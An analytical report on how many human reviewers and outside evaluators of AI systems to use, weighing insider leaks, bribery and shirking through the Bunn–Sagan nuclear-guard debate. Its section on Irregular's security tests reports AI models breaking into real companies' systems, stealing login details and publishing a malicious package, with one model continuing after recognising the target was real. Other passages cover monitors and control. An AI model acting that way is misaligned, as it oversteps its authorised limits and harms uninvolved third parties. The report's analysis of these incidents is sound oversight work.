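Bunn and Sagan give two reasons not to rely on screening. First, checks often miss existing problems. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, passed lie detector tests. Second, an employee who was trustworthy when hired may not remain so. Smirnov and the coerced managers at the Northern Bank are examples.

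A check also depends on what earlier supervisors were willing to write down. In 2009 Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist, shot and killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas. For years he had defended suicide bombers in front of colleagues and superiors, yet all his officer evaluation reports were positive. The army was short of officers of his rank, which discouraged supervisors from giving bad ratings. It kept more detailed files only locally and destroyed them when an officer moved to another post.

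Screening for dishonesty may also miss people who act on principle. Two employees of an American nuclear power plant damaged fuel there because they thought the plant's safeguards were inadequate, then held a press conference about it. Both had served in the nuclear navy with the highest clearances and had passed a psychological test. A reviewer who thinks an AI developer is behaving recklessly might leak material for similar reasons.

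A 1980 NRC study, which Hoffman and colleagues cite, concluded that better screening could prevent only 15% of insider incidents. This is a rough estimate of what stricter checks would add to existing screening. It leaves out the benefit of the existing screening, because people whom employers had already turned away could not be among the insiders.

If stricter checks reduced compromise among reviewers by the same 15%, a rate of 1% would fall to 0.85%. In the worked example, a third reviewer is worthwhile only if the rate is below 0.68%, so the checks would have to prevent about a third of incidents to justify adding one.

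## Judging whether a larger team contains an insider or makes one more likely

This report has so far assumed the same compromise rate for every team, so that each new reviewer simply adds one more chance of betrayal. In practice, a large team can sometimes stop a traitor who would have defeated a small one. But the hiring that enlarges a team may also let in less reliable people and leave managers less time to supervise everyone else.

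### Outnumbering a traitor

In his 2004 reply to Sagan, Bunn imagines five guards facing three attackers. If one guard secretly sides with the attackers, the fight becomes four against four, and the site is in serious trouble. With twenty guards, it becomes nineteen against four, and the traitor should make little difference.

The larger force is more likely to include a traitor. If each guard has a 1% chance of being compromised, the chance of at least one traitor is 18% among twenty guards and 5% among five. But one traitor among the five makes the two sides equal in number, while the attackers would need nine traitors among the twenty to outnumber the loyal guards. That practically never happens if guards turn independently, but they don't always. At the Federal Reserve branch, 11 of the 16 people in the coin department belonged to one ring.

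Counting the guards also leaves out what a traitor can do before the fight starts. A guard who switches off an alarm at night may let the attackers in before most of the other nineteen guards know. Indira Gandhi's other guards were nearby but came too late to save her.

Bunn also points out that a larger force can staff a two-person rule, which requires two authorised people to be present for a sensitive act or to agree to it. Such a rule is routine for people who handle nuclear weapons, and Russia's nuclear weapons guards use three people. A small force may not have enough staff to follow the rule. Keeping one guard at a post day and night takes 168 hours a week, or just over four people working 40 hours each, and keeping two there takes more than eight.

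Both arguments apply to reviewers' decisions. Suppose reviewers decide on each output by majority vote. As in the worked example, each honest reviewer misses 20% of bad outputs, independently of the others, and the compromise rate is 1% a year.

| Reviewers voting | Bad outputs approved if all are honest | Bad outputs approved if one is corrupt | Chance that at least one is compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
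| 3 | 10% | 36% | 3.0% |
| 5 | 6% | 18% | 4.9% |
| 9 | 2% | 6% | 8.6% |

Nine reviewers with a traitor among them approve about as many bad outputs as five honest reviewers. Bunn is therefore right that having more reviewers can make up for a traitor when decisions are made by vote.

A larger team doesn't protect against leaks in the same way, because loyal colleagues can't undo a leak by outvoting the person who sold the transcript. A two-person rule helps only a little. A partner in the room may stop a reviewer from photographing the screen but can't stop the reviewer from remembering what was on it, and the partner sees the material too. Bunn's reply is therefore much more reassuring to an organisation that mainly fears bad outputs than to one that mainly fears leaks.

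### How fast effectiveness falls

A larger force also has to make use of its numbers, which depends on how much its members relax as it grows. In Sagan's model of social shirking, each guard's effectiveness starts at 75% and falls by 15 points with every addition. If *e* is the effectiveness of each guard, and the force succeeds whenever at least one guard does, its chance of success is

1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ

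Besides the two models that multiply effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95, Bunn considered one in which guards become more effective as the force grows, up to a point. He included it because guards at some American nuclear power plants had told interviewers that they felt hopelessly outgunned and would probably run from a terrorist attack. Guards who thought they could win would be more likely to stay and fight. In this model, a lone guard is 10% effective, and each added guard multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 1.2 until the force reaches ten, and by 0.95 after that.

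| Guards | Subtract 15 points | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 | Rise, then decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 10% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% | 23% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% | 37% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% | 53% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% | 69% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% | 82% |
| 15 | 0% | 70% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 30 | 0% | 18% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

Sagan's force works best with two guards. Multiplying by 0.85 instead of subtracting 15 points raises the best size to five, although the first added guard has about the same effect in both models.

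Bunn prefers multiplying because so many sites employ large guard forces. If that counts against Sagan's curve, it also counts against the 0.85 curve and favours a milder decline. Bunn writes that the 0.85 curve never collapses, which is true on his chart, where the largest force has fifteen guards, but by thirty guards success is down to 18%. The argument from large guard forces also assumes that the people running these sites know what works, which is part of what Sagan disputes.

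Bunn doesn't think reasoning from first principles can settle which curve is right, so he proposed collecting data from the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already stage. Computer models were not much help. Simulations from a widely used program, based on records of real fights between small units, showed that more guards did better, but the program did not explicitly represent shirking or the other effects in dispute.

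Bunn also objects to measuring effectiveness as a percentage without specifying the size of the attack. A force that would almost certainly beat three attackers may lose to ten, so extra guards can look useless because the assumed attack is small. American regulators therefore set a "design basis threat", the attack that a site must be able to defeat. They raised it for nuclear power plants in April 2003. The new number of attackers is secret but reportedly far smaller than the four teams of four or five who struck on 11 September 2001.

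Miss rates have the same weakness. Three reviewers might catch nearly every careless error and still miss most of the outputs that someone designed to fool them. A third reviewer who seems unnecessary for catching careless errors could be valuable for catching deliberate deception.

Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, tried to derive shirking from people's incentives. Each member of a team decides how hard to look for errors, and everyone suffers the same penalty *B* if an error gets past the whole team. Each member settles on a miss probability *p* at which a little more effort would cost as much as it saved in expected penalties:

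*p*₀ × *p*ⁿ⁻¹ × *B* = −*c*′(*p*)

Here *p*₀ is the chance that there is an error to find, and *c*(*p*) is the effort a member needs to keep their chance of missing it down to *p*. As the team grows, *p* rises, because a colleague would probably catch the error anyway.

In Cheng's model, adding people helps only if halving someone's miss probability more than doubles the effort needed to reduce it further. If that effort less than doubles, the team gets worse. If it exactly doubles, the extra people make no difference. For example, if one person alone would miss 10% of errors, two would each miss 32% and three would each miss 46%, so every team would miss 10%. If the effort quadruples, the team's miss rate falls from 10% to 4.6% with two people and 3.2% with three. If they checked independently and each still missed only 10%, those rates would be 1% and 0.1%.

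Cheng's argument is mathematical and includes no measurements, so it can't show which case applies to real reviewers. Cheng also assumes that everyone receives the same penalty for a shared failure. An organisation could probably reduce the shirking by holding reviewers responsible for their own misses, even when a colleague catches the error.

### When growth raises the compromise rate

Bunn defends larger forces but gives several reasons why rapid growth can make guards worse. Managers who need people quickly may shorten background checks, lower their standards and cut training, especially when many sites are competing for the same recruits. If they make existing guards work longer hours instead, the guards may become tired and demoralised. Owners worried about cost may hold down pay, which leaves guards feeling less valued.

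Bunn cites some evidence, from interviews with guards and other sources, that all of this was happening at some American nuclear power plants after regulators ordered more security in response to the 11 September attacks. He gives no figures and doesn't report that any of the new guards proved disloyal. He links only the lighter checks directly to insider risk, though it seems plausible that tired, underpaid staff are also easier to bribe.

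Small differences in the compromise rate matter. If each of ten new hires has a 2% chance of being compromised in a year instead of 1%, the chance that at least one is compromised rises from 10% to 18%. Stretched supervision can be worse than careless hiring because it also affects existing staff. The table shows what could happen when a team of ten doubles in size.

| Team | Chance that at least one is compromised |
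|---|---|
| The original ten at 1% | 10% |
| Twenty, all at 1% | 18% |
| The original ten at 1%, ten new people at 2% | 26% |
| Twenty, all at 2% | 33% |

In the example organisation, which would lose $50m from a leak, hiring the third reviewer was already a poor choice because it added $0.49m of leak risk. If the hire also raised everyone's compromise rate from 1% to 1.5%, the added risk would be $1.22m. Hiring the second reviewer is safer because, before counting pay, it remains worthwhile unless it raises the rate for both reviewers above about 2.1%, more than double the original 1%.

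Most of Bunn's reasons concern how fast a force grows, so an organisation can avoid much of the danger by hiring slowly and checking everyone properly. This would keep the rate of insiders from rising but wouldn't bring it to zero. Slow hiring also doesn't solve the supervision problem, since twenty people need more supervision than ten, however gradually they were hired.

### Ghaffarzadegan's simulation

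Supervision determines the outcome in Ghaffarzadegan's simulation. An early version of the paper, from 2007, includes the equations, so readers can follow the collapse step by step.

The simulated site needs ten guards and has eight. Officials take about six months to notice a change in security and about three months to hire. When they think security is 10% too low, they try to enlarge the force by 10%. If nothing else changes, security reaches its target.

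Ghaffarzadegan then adds infiltration to the model, and it becomes more likely once the site has more than ten guards, the most its managers can properly supervise. Infiltrators strengthen the attackers, so the site needs a larger force than before, and officials keep hiring until they reach the budget limit.

Without the delays and random variation, the equations give these results, where security is the number of guards divided by the number needed.

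| Guards | Chance that each is an infiltrator | Guards needed | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.04% | 10.3 | 78% |
| 10 | 0.05% | 10.5 | 95% |
| 11 | 0.1% | 11.1 | 99% |
| 12 | 1% | 22 | 55% |
| 15 | 1.3% | 29 | 51% |
| 20 | 1.5% | 40 | 50% |

Security almost reaches the target with eleven guards, then nearly halves when the twelfth arrives.

The fall comes entirely from the rising infiltration rate. If the rate stayed at 0.05%, every added guard would make the site more secure, and eleven would be enough to reach the target. In the same equations, each guard improves security at any constant rate, although at 1% or above the site would never reach the target. So the model supports a version of Sagan's argument in which growth makes each guard more likely to be a traitor, but not the simpler version in which more guards are dangerous merely because each one might be. Ghaffarzadegan therefore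 recommends expanding supervision along with the force.

The fall is sharp because of two numbers that Ghaffarzadegan chose. The infiltration rate jumps tenfold between the eleventh guard and the twelfth, and a single infiltrator would add ten times the attackers' original strength. No field data support either number. The simulation shows that stretched supervision could produce the collapse Sagan feared, but an organisation can't use it to work out how many people its managers can safely supervise.

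In the abstract of the 2008 article, Ghaffarzadegan says the results support two of Sagan's three objections, infiltration and shirking, although only infiltration makes the system backfire. The 2007 equations suggest that shirking can also make a larger force less secure. Each guard is fully effective in a force of ten but only 70% effective in a force of twelve, so twelve guards do the work of 8.4. It takes 18 guards to do the work of ten again. Ghaffarzadegan doesn't count this as backfiring because officials keep hiring until security recovers, but a site that could afford only twelve guards would be safer with ten.

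To represent overcompensation, Ghaffarzadegan has officials open additional risky facilities when they feel secure and use them less when they are worried. The second response softens the effect of infiltration. But over a longer period, officials keep adding facilities until the site is vulnerable. Starting with weaker attackers delays this collapse but does not prevent it.

### Other replies to Sagan

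Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, considered redundancy of "little relevance" to nuclear security and called for a risk-informed approach. This generally means considering how likely each kind of attack is and how much damage it would do, then spending money where it reduces the risk most. That is sensible advice, but a risk analysis would still have to include insiders, because a disloyal guard can open the gate whether or not the guards count as backups for each other.

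Carroll's *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle* (2004) is closer to Sagan. Carroll argues that people whose checks are technically independent may still influence each other, which he calls being "socially coupled". He discusses Sagan's example of two American F-15 pilots who were supposed to act independently when they shot down two friendly Black Hawk helicopters over Iraq. He also warns that real operations always depart from a design's assumptions, and notes that nuclear plants which suffered serious accidents were outside their intended operating conditions. Similarly, two reviewers who are supposed to judge each output separately may in practice ask each other for advice.

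In *Redundancy in Designs*, Yellman (2006) argues that an earlier article in the same journal, which Ghaffarzadegan identifies as Sagan's, overemphasised the pitfalls of redundancy. He distinguishes cascading failures, in which one component's failure causes others, from failures that share an external cause. He illustrates both with the service record of airliner engines.

A corrupt reviewer who recruits a colleague starts a cascade, and each reviewer added to a team is another person who could start one. A competitor who sets out to bribe the whole team is an external cause, and that risk doesn't necessarily grow with the size of the team.

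In *On the value of redundancy subject to common-cause failures*, Hoepfer, Saleh and Marais (2009) responded to several articles claiming that redundancy backfires. They argue that its value depends on how common shared failures are, and they calculate a "redundancy-relevance boundary" showing how much redundancy is worth having as that varies. They also count the cost of the extra components. The break-even compromise rates in the worked example similarly show when adding reviewers is worthwhile, but they assume that the compromise rate doesn't change with the size of the team. If the rate rises as the team grows, the larger team's rate is the one to compare with the break-even rates.

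Westrum (2004), in *Increasing the Number of Guards at Nuclear Power Plants*, thinks a plant's culture matters more than the size of its guard force. He wants to support plants with what he calls a "generative" culture, in which people share information freely and act on problems. Many nuclear installations are nothing like this, and Westrum doubts that more guards would improve them much. The same is probably true of review teams. If reviewers are afraid to report a colleague who is copying transcripts, a new reviewer could also leak them and probably wouldn't report anyone else who did.

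## Listing what human reviewers and outside evaluators of AI can reach

Reviewers can leak only what their job lets them see and misuse only the powers it gives them. Four kinds of people check AI systems, and their access differs widely. Raters score a chatbot's answers. Safety staff read flagged conversations. Approvers decide whether an AI agent, a system that can act by running code or sending messages, may take a given step. Outside evaluators work for another organisation and test or audit a developer's models.

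| Role | Sees | Can change | Works for | Access usually lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater | Ordinary conversations, often without account details | Scores that may shape later models | The developer or a contractor | As long as the job |
| Safety staff | Flagged conversations, which are often sensitive | Whether a case goes further, sometimes to the police | The developer or a contractor | As long as the job |
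| Approver | The proposed step and the files the agent is using | Whether the step goes ahead | The organisation using the agent | One task or one post |
| Outside evaluator | Unreleased models, and sometimes internal documents | How the tests run and what the findings are | A non-profit, a company or a government institute | Days to months |

### Raters and safety staff

On its page about consumer data, OpenAI says its staff and outside service providers may open a user's chats for four reasons: to investigate abuse or a security incident, provide support, handle legal matters, or improve the company's models. Users can opt out of only the last. OpenAI restricts access to people who need it, requires them to complete security and privacy training first, and logs every access. It doesn't state how many people have access or how long each keeps it, so an outsider can't estimate the risk from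 the reviewer pool.

Google disconnects Gemini conversations from the user's account before reviewers see them, according to the notice quoted in *Human Reviewer Access to Conversations* by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks privacy policies. Google stores conversations for up to 18 months by default, but ConductAtlas also quotes a three-year limit for reviewed feedback and the conversations attached to it. Users can't shorten this period by deleting their history. Google (2025) explained in its March notice that it keeps reviewed conversations separately, along with details such as language, device type and location. TechRadar's *From chatterbox to archive* noted that Google had not made clear whether the reviewers were its own staff or contractors.

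Removing the account name doesn't fully protect users, because people often type their own names, employers and medical histories into a chat.

Anthropic lets users opt out of having their chats used for training, but a clause that ConductAtlas quotes still allows it to use conversations flagged for safety review to improve its models. Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* lists material flagged for "safety, security, or policy review" as a separate category. OpenAI may likewise keep a temporary chat, which never appears in the user's history, for up to 30 days for safety purposes. Opting out therefore reduces what raters can see much more than what safety staff can see.

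Safety staff also have more power than raters, who can distort some training data if they are careless or corrupt. If ChatGPT detects a risk of physical harm to other people, the conversation can go to a human reviewer and then to law enforcement, according to BGR's *OpenAI Monitors ChatGPT Chats To Keep Everyone Safe*. A careless or corrupt safety reviewer might ignore a real threat, or send the police to the home of someone who was writing a crime novel.

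### People who approve an agent's steps

Someone who approves a coding agent's commands has narrower but more immediate access. They may see only one project, but it could include passwords and customer records. Each command runs as soon as they approve it, so there may be no later chance to catch a mistake.

Developers also employ people to judge what automated monitors flag. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company checks the tasks it uses to train its models. Some tasks reward cheating, and a model trained on them may learn to cheat elsewhere. During a month-long freeze in April 2026, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the tasks in its main training mix for various problems. But human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have.

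The human check made the automated one less effective, even though nobody leaked anything or acted in bad faith. An inventory of access should therefore include anyone who can overrule an alarm, even if they see nothing confidential. Anthropic has since begun tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag. It also reports cutting the number of accounts, human and automated, with standing access to systems that hold customer data or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Automated accounts belong in the inventory too, because anyone who takes one over gets its access.

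### Outside evaluators

Outside evaluators often see models that the public can't use. In a survey published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it had given outside testers early versions of its o3 model as well as release candidates. The testers included the non-profits METR and Apollo Research, the company Pattern Labs, and the US and UK governments' AI safety institutes.

METR (2026) lists what it received for a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. METR could query the final model and a "railfree" version, apparently one with fewer safeguards, and could read the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI also sent a technical guide and answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post about the results.

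Reviewing a company's own account of its risks can require access to confidential information. For a 2025 pilot, METR received unredacted internal documents from Anthropic, written answers to questions and interviews with key employees. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied on internal tests and a staff survey that the company had not published, and METR mentions in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it already had some of this material from other collaborations. An evaluator's access can thus build up over several projects, and evaluators can still remember what they read after their accounts are closed.

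The tests themselves have also become riskier. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) says that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots. A chatbot can produce only text, but an agent under test may have a computer, hacking tools and, if someone has made a mistake, an internet connection.

### Leaks through reviewers and their suppliers

In July 2019 a contractor who reviewed Dutch-language recordings from Google Assistant let the Belgian broadcaster VRT hear more than 1,000 of them. The assistant had made 153 of these when nobody had meant to activate it. Google had removed the account names, but VRT's reporters found some of the people using addresses they had spoken aloud. Google paused its human review of recordings while it investigated the leak. The contractor was a whistleblower, and the public had good reason to know what the leak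 revealed.

Test versions of Roomba robot vacuums photographed the insides of homes in 2020, and the manufacturer, iRobot, sent images to the data-labelling company Scale AI. Contract workers in Venezuela then posted some of them in private social media groups. MIT Technology Review, which reported the leak in December 2022, obtained 15 of the images, including one of a woman on a toilet. iRobot said that the people in the homes had agreed to the recording and that it was ending its relationship with the supplier responsible. The workers broke the rules, but there is no sign that they wanted to hurt anyone or were paid for the pictures.

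In June 2025, Business Insider reporters found that Scale AI had also carelessly left 85 online documents open to anyone with the right link. The documents ran to thousands of pages about work for clients such as Google, Meta and xAI. The company had shared its labellers' instructions through public links, so the exposure did not require a disloyal reviewer. Scale then switched off public sharing.

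Outsiders can also get in through a supplier. In 2026 unauthorised users reached Claude Mythos, a restricted-access Anthropic model, using information from an earlier data breach. Tom's Hardware (2026) describes a chain of breaches at outside companies, including LiteLLM, which attackers had allegedly breached because of false security credentials from one of its own suppliers. A developer that brings in an outside reviewer therefore also takes on some risk from the reviewer's suppliers, which it has probably never checked.

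It can be hard to tell whether a disclosure is a leak. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, told CNBC they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni also wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If so, the firings may have made outside review less useful, whether or not the three broke the policies, because evaluators rely on staff to tell them where to look.

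None of these is a clear case of malice, such as a reviewer selling transcripts to a competitor. That is only weak evidence that such sales are rare, because a seller would try to hide them.

A leak by a reviewer also doesn't show that total harm would have been lower with fewer reviewers. That depends on how much harm the reviewers prevented, which news reports about a leak don't cover. In the worked example, two reviewers are the best number, but that team still has a 2% chance of a leak each year, so a leak wouldn't mean the organisation was wrong to hire the second reviewer.

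### Irregular's tests

An outside evaluator can cause damage without leaking anything or intending harm. In the spring of 2026, models from four developers broke into real companies' systems during security tests run with Irregular, a Tel Aviv company formerly called Pattern Labs. OpenAI listed Pattern Labs among the testers in its survey answers.

The tests were "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of information. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that Irregular's engineers invented a name for the target company and didn't notice that it matched a real website. The test machines also had internet access by mistake. Most runs stayed inside the simulation, but in a few the model found the real site and attacked it.

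| Developer | What its models entered | When it became public |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Systems of three organisations | 30 July |
| OpenAI | One website | 4 August |
| Meta | One outside service | 5 August |
| Google | Systems of three companies | 18 September |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the fullest account. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into a real system. Four hit the same company, where the model took login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another run, a model published a malicious software package on a public site. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real computers ran it. In the last, the model scanned about 9,000 targets before breaking into one company's application.

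OpenAI (2026) describes a model that exploited a basic weakness in a real website and used login details it had found. Google's Gemini guessed passwords in one run and used login details from public pages in two others, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). Google said Gemini stopped once it identified the systems as real, and that the companies suffered no damage.

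The developers disagree about who was to blame. A Meta spokesman attributed the breach to "a misconfiguration by Irregular" (Griffin and Metz, *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*). Anthropic described a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, said that both could have checked more carefully, and chose to approach the fixes as if the responsibility were its own. Anthropic's account seems fairer than Meta's, at least for its own tests, because Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access without checking.

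The setup was only one cause. One of Anthropic's models recognised that the company it was attacking was real and carried on, while another stopped when it reached the same conclusion. Anthropic first called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values, but a month later it said they also reflected two failures of values, motivated reasoning and recklessness. Google does not consider its own incidents to be cases of misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions.

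Constantin (2026) argues in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that the pattern was largely one problem at one supplier. Irregular likewise traces all four disclosures to a single test scenario. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, which attributes its three incidents to three different scenarios, only one of which involved the matching name. But all the incidents involved unintended internet access, so four developers that each thought they were buying a separate check had bought checks with the same fault. This is a common-mode failure, and hiring Irregular as an additional tester would have introduced the same fault.

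The worked example also leaves out the victims in this case, which were outside companies that had never agreed to take part in a test. Irregular found no evidence that its customers had lost any data. A developer that counts only its own losses will therefore underestimate the harm a careless evaluator can cause.

Anthropic's earliest incident dates from April, but nobody at Anthropic or Irregular noticed until late July. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed either. Such breaches are hard to spot because every log from a hacking test is full of suspicious activity, and because these happened in fewer than 1 in 10,000 simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Irregular also typically has only 48 to 72 hours to finish a round of testing.

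Reading a sample of the logs wouldn't have been a reliable way to find the six bad runs among 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. Someone who read a random 10% of the transcripts and recognised every breach among them would still have had a 53% chance (0.9⁶) of seeing none of the six. Anthropic says it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts.

The UK's AI Security Institute caught a similar problem much sooner. It had deliberately given models internet access for a test that began on 25 July, without telling them exactly how they could use it. Models from OpenAI and another developer went beyond the test's limits in 19 recorded events. The institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. The institute found its problem in three days, while Irregular's went unnoticed for about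 three months. This is only one comparison, and unusual transfers may have been easier to detect than what happened at Irregular, but it suggests that an evaluator's monitoring deserves as much attention as its good intentions.

Anthropic paused outside security tests of unreleased models and then set conditions for restarting them. Testers must block the test's internet access by default and verify the block before each evaluation. They must also tell the model what it may attack and run a monitor that can stop the test. Anthropic now wants the limits phrased as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a model told that it has no access may treat everything it reaches as fake.

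### The case for more outside evaluators

The Irregular incidents came to light when an extra review of old transcripts exposed a fault that an outside tester and several developers had missed. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a different test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 27 July, Anthropic told Irregular what it had found, and Irregular notified OpenAI two days later.

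Outsiders can also notice problems that a company's own staff have stopped seeing. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives protection against blind spots as one reason to invite them. In October 2026, METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit, had spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. They found several new weaknesses. With that access, they could presumably have leaked something as well, but OpenAI now knows about weaknesses that a misbehaving agent might otherwise have found first.

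In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. The pledges are voluntary, but an Illinois law will require annual independent audits from 2028, so more outsiders will get regular access whatever the companies decide.

The companies' worry is close to Sagan's. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, they feared that embedded evaluators might carry trade secrets to rivals. The safeguards under discussion included having company staff watch evaluators work and barring people embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The companies also sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish, although Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions.

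Anthropic published its terms a few days later, and Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes their three levels.

| Level | Access | Right to publish | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A narrow investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, which reviews biological and chemical risks |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions | None named |
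| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second level | METR |

Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, and METR can object publicly to a redaction without revealing what was removed.

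OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months, with access to selected unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems. They will assess whether models could secretly work against OpenAI and whether its safeguards would detect this. OpenAI may redact confidential information, but it may not redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the agreements and the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised.

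The added risk of a leak from these teams is probably small if hundreds of employees can already open the same documents. Unlike most employees, evaluators work with several competing developers, but employees also leave for rivals and take what they know with them.

Customer data is different because far fewer people may need to see it and the users haven't agreed to an audit. Anthropic's decision to withhold it from METR removes one of the worst possible leaks. It should hardly hinder METR's work, which is to study the models and the company's practices.

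The small number of evaluators may be a more serious problem. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI and is also investigating the Irregular incidents. Separate teams could keep one company's secrets from the other, but they would do less about a blind spot in METR's methods, which would affect the evaluations of both companies.

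## Checking how a reviewer's decision can be bought, forced or swayed

Most of the AI reviewers who leaked material in the cases above acted on their own, out of conscience or carelessness. But an outsider who wants something from a review team can also look for a reviewer to use. They might offer money, threaten a reviewer's family, get an accomplice onto the team, or argue persuasively. Whether a larger team makes this harder depends on what the outsider wants.

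An outsider needs only one reviewer to get a leak, or to block an output that every reviewer must approve. Getting a bad output approved under that rule takes all of them. If the outsider tries every reviewer and has an independent 10% chance of succeeding with each, adding reviewers makes a leak or a block more likely and a bad approval less likely.

| Reviewers | Attacker wins over at least one | Attacker wins over all |
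|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 1% |
| 3 | 27% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.001% |

The middle column gives the chance of a leak or a blocked output, and this chance rises with every hire. The right-hand column gives the chance that the attacker can guarantee approval when everyone must agree. If one approval is enough, the middle column gives that chance instead.

Reviewers' honest mistakes make approval somewhat easier to get than the right-hand column suggests. At the worked example's 20% miss rate, an attacker who controls one of two reviewers gets a bad output approved 20% of the time, and an attacker who controls one of three gets it approved 4% of the time.

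An attacker may instead want reviewers to keep quiet about a problem. If any reviewer can raise the alarm alone, the attacker has to silence everyone who noticed, so a larger team is safer.

### Bribery at Coinbase

In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed some of its overseas support staff to hand over customer data. According to Bloomberg Tax's *Coinbase Sued Over Bribed Workers’ Disclosure of User Data* (2025), the data included names, addresses, partial bank account numbers and images of identity documents. It did not include passwords or the private keys that control a customer's cryptocurrency. In its filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Coinbase estimated that remediation and customer reimbursements would cost $180 million to $400 million. Fortune (2025) reported that the criminals demanded $20 million and that Coinbase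 refused to pay.

Coinbase's notice to the Maine Attorney General lists 69,461 affected people and describes the breach as "insider wrongdoing". The estimated cost is therefore roughly $2,600 to $5,800 per affected customer, though Coinbase made the estimate within days of learning about the extortion attempt, and the final cost may have been different.

The notice, which Infosecurity Magazine quotes, blames "a small number of individuals" at the overseas support sites. Giving more people access increases the risk of this kind of attack, because each is another person the criminals can approach.

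Low pay may have made the bribes more tempting. White, a newsletter writer, says the support agents reportedly earned less than $5,000 a year. The ransom demand was at least 4,000 times that, so criminals who expected to collect it could have offered agents more than any realistic pay rise. Better pay might still help, because a well-paid employee has more to lose. Bribes could also tempt low-paid raters if the conversations they read are worth a lot to someone.

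A larger staff does have one advantage against bribery, which is that it contains more people who might report an offer. Suppose that criminals approach staff one at a time, that each person accepts with probability *b* and reports the offer with probability *r*, and that a report ends the attack. The chance that the criminals succeed with a staff of *n* is

*b* ÷ (*b* + *r*) × [1 − (1 − *b* − *r*)ⁿ]

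The part in square brackets is the chance that somebody accepts or reports before the criminals run out of people. The fraction is the chance that an acceptance comes first. The table assumes that 5% of staff would accept.

| Staff with access | Nobody reports | 20% would report | 50% would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 15% | 9% |
| 20 | 64% | 20% | 9% |
| 100 | 99% | 20% | 9% |

If nobody reports bribe offers, expanding the pool from 5 reviewers to 100 makes a successful bribe almost certain. If one reviewer in five would report an offer, the risk levels off at 20%. These rates are invented, and the calculation understates the risk if criminals approach many people at once or managers ignore reports. But it suggests that an organisation with many reviewers should care a lot about whether its staff would report a bribe offer and know whom to tell.

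Coinbase may have been slow to learn how serious the problem was. The notice dates the breach to 26 December 2024 and its discovery to 11 May 2025. Arab News' *Coinbase warns of up to $400 million hit from cyberattack* (2025) reports that someone emailed the company that day claiming to have its data. White writes that outside security researchers had been warning for months about scammers who seemed to have private Coinbase information.

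### Coercion at the Northern Bank

The two-person rule at the Northern Bank's vault didn't stop the 2004 robbery, because the robbers reportedly took both managers' families hostage. But it did make the crime harder, since the gang had to send armed men to two homes and control two households overnight. In 2009, by contrast, a gang in Dublin took €7.6 million from the Bank of Ireland by coercing one junior employee, whose girlfriend and two other people they held hostage.

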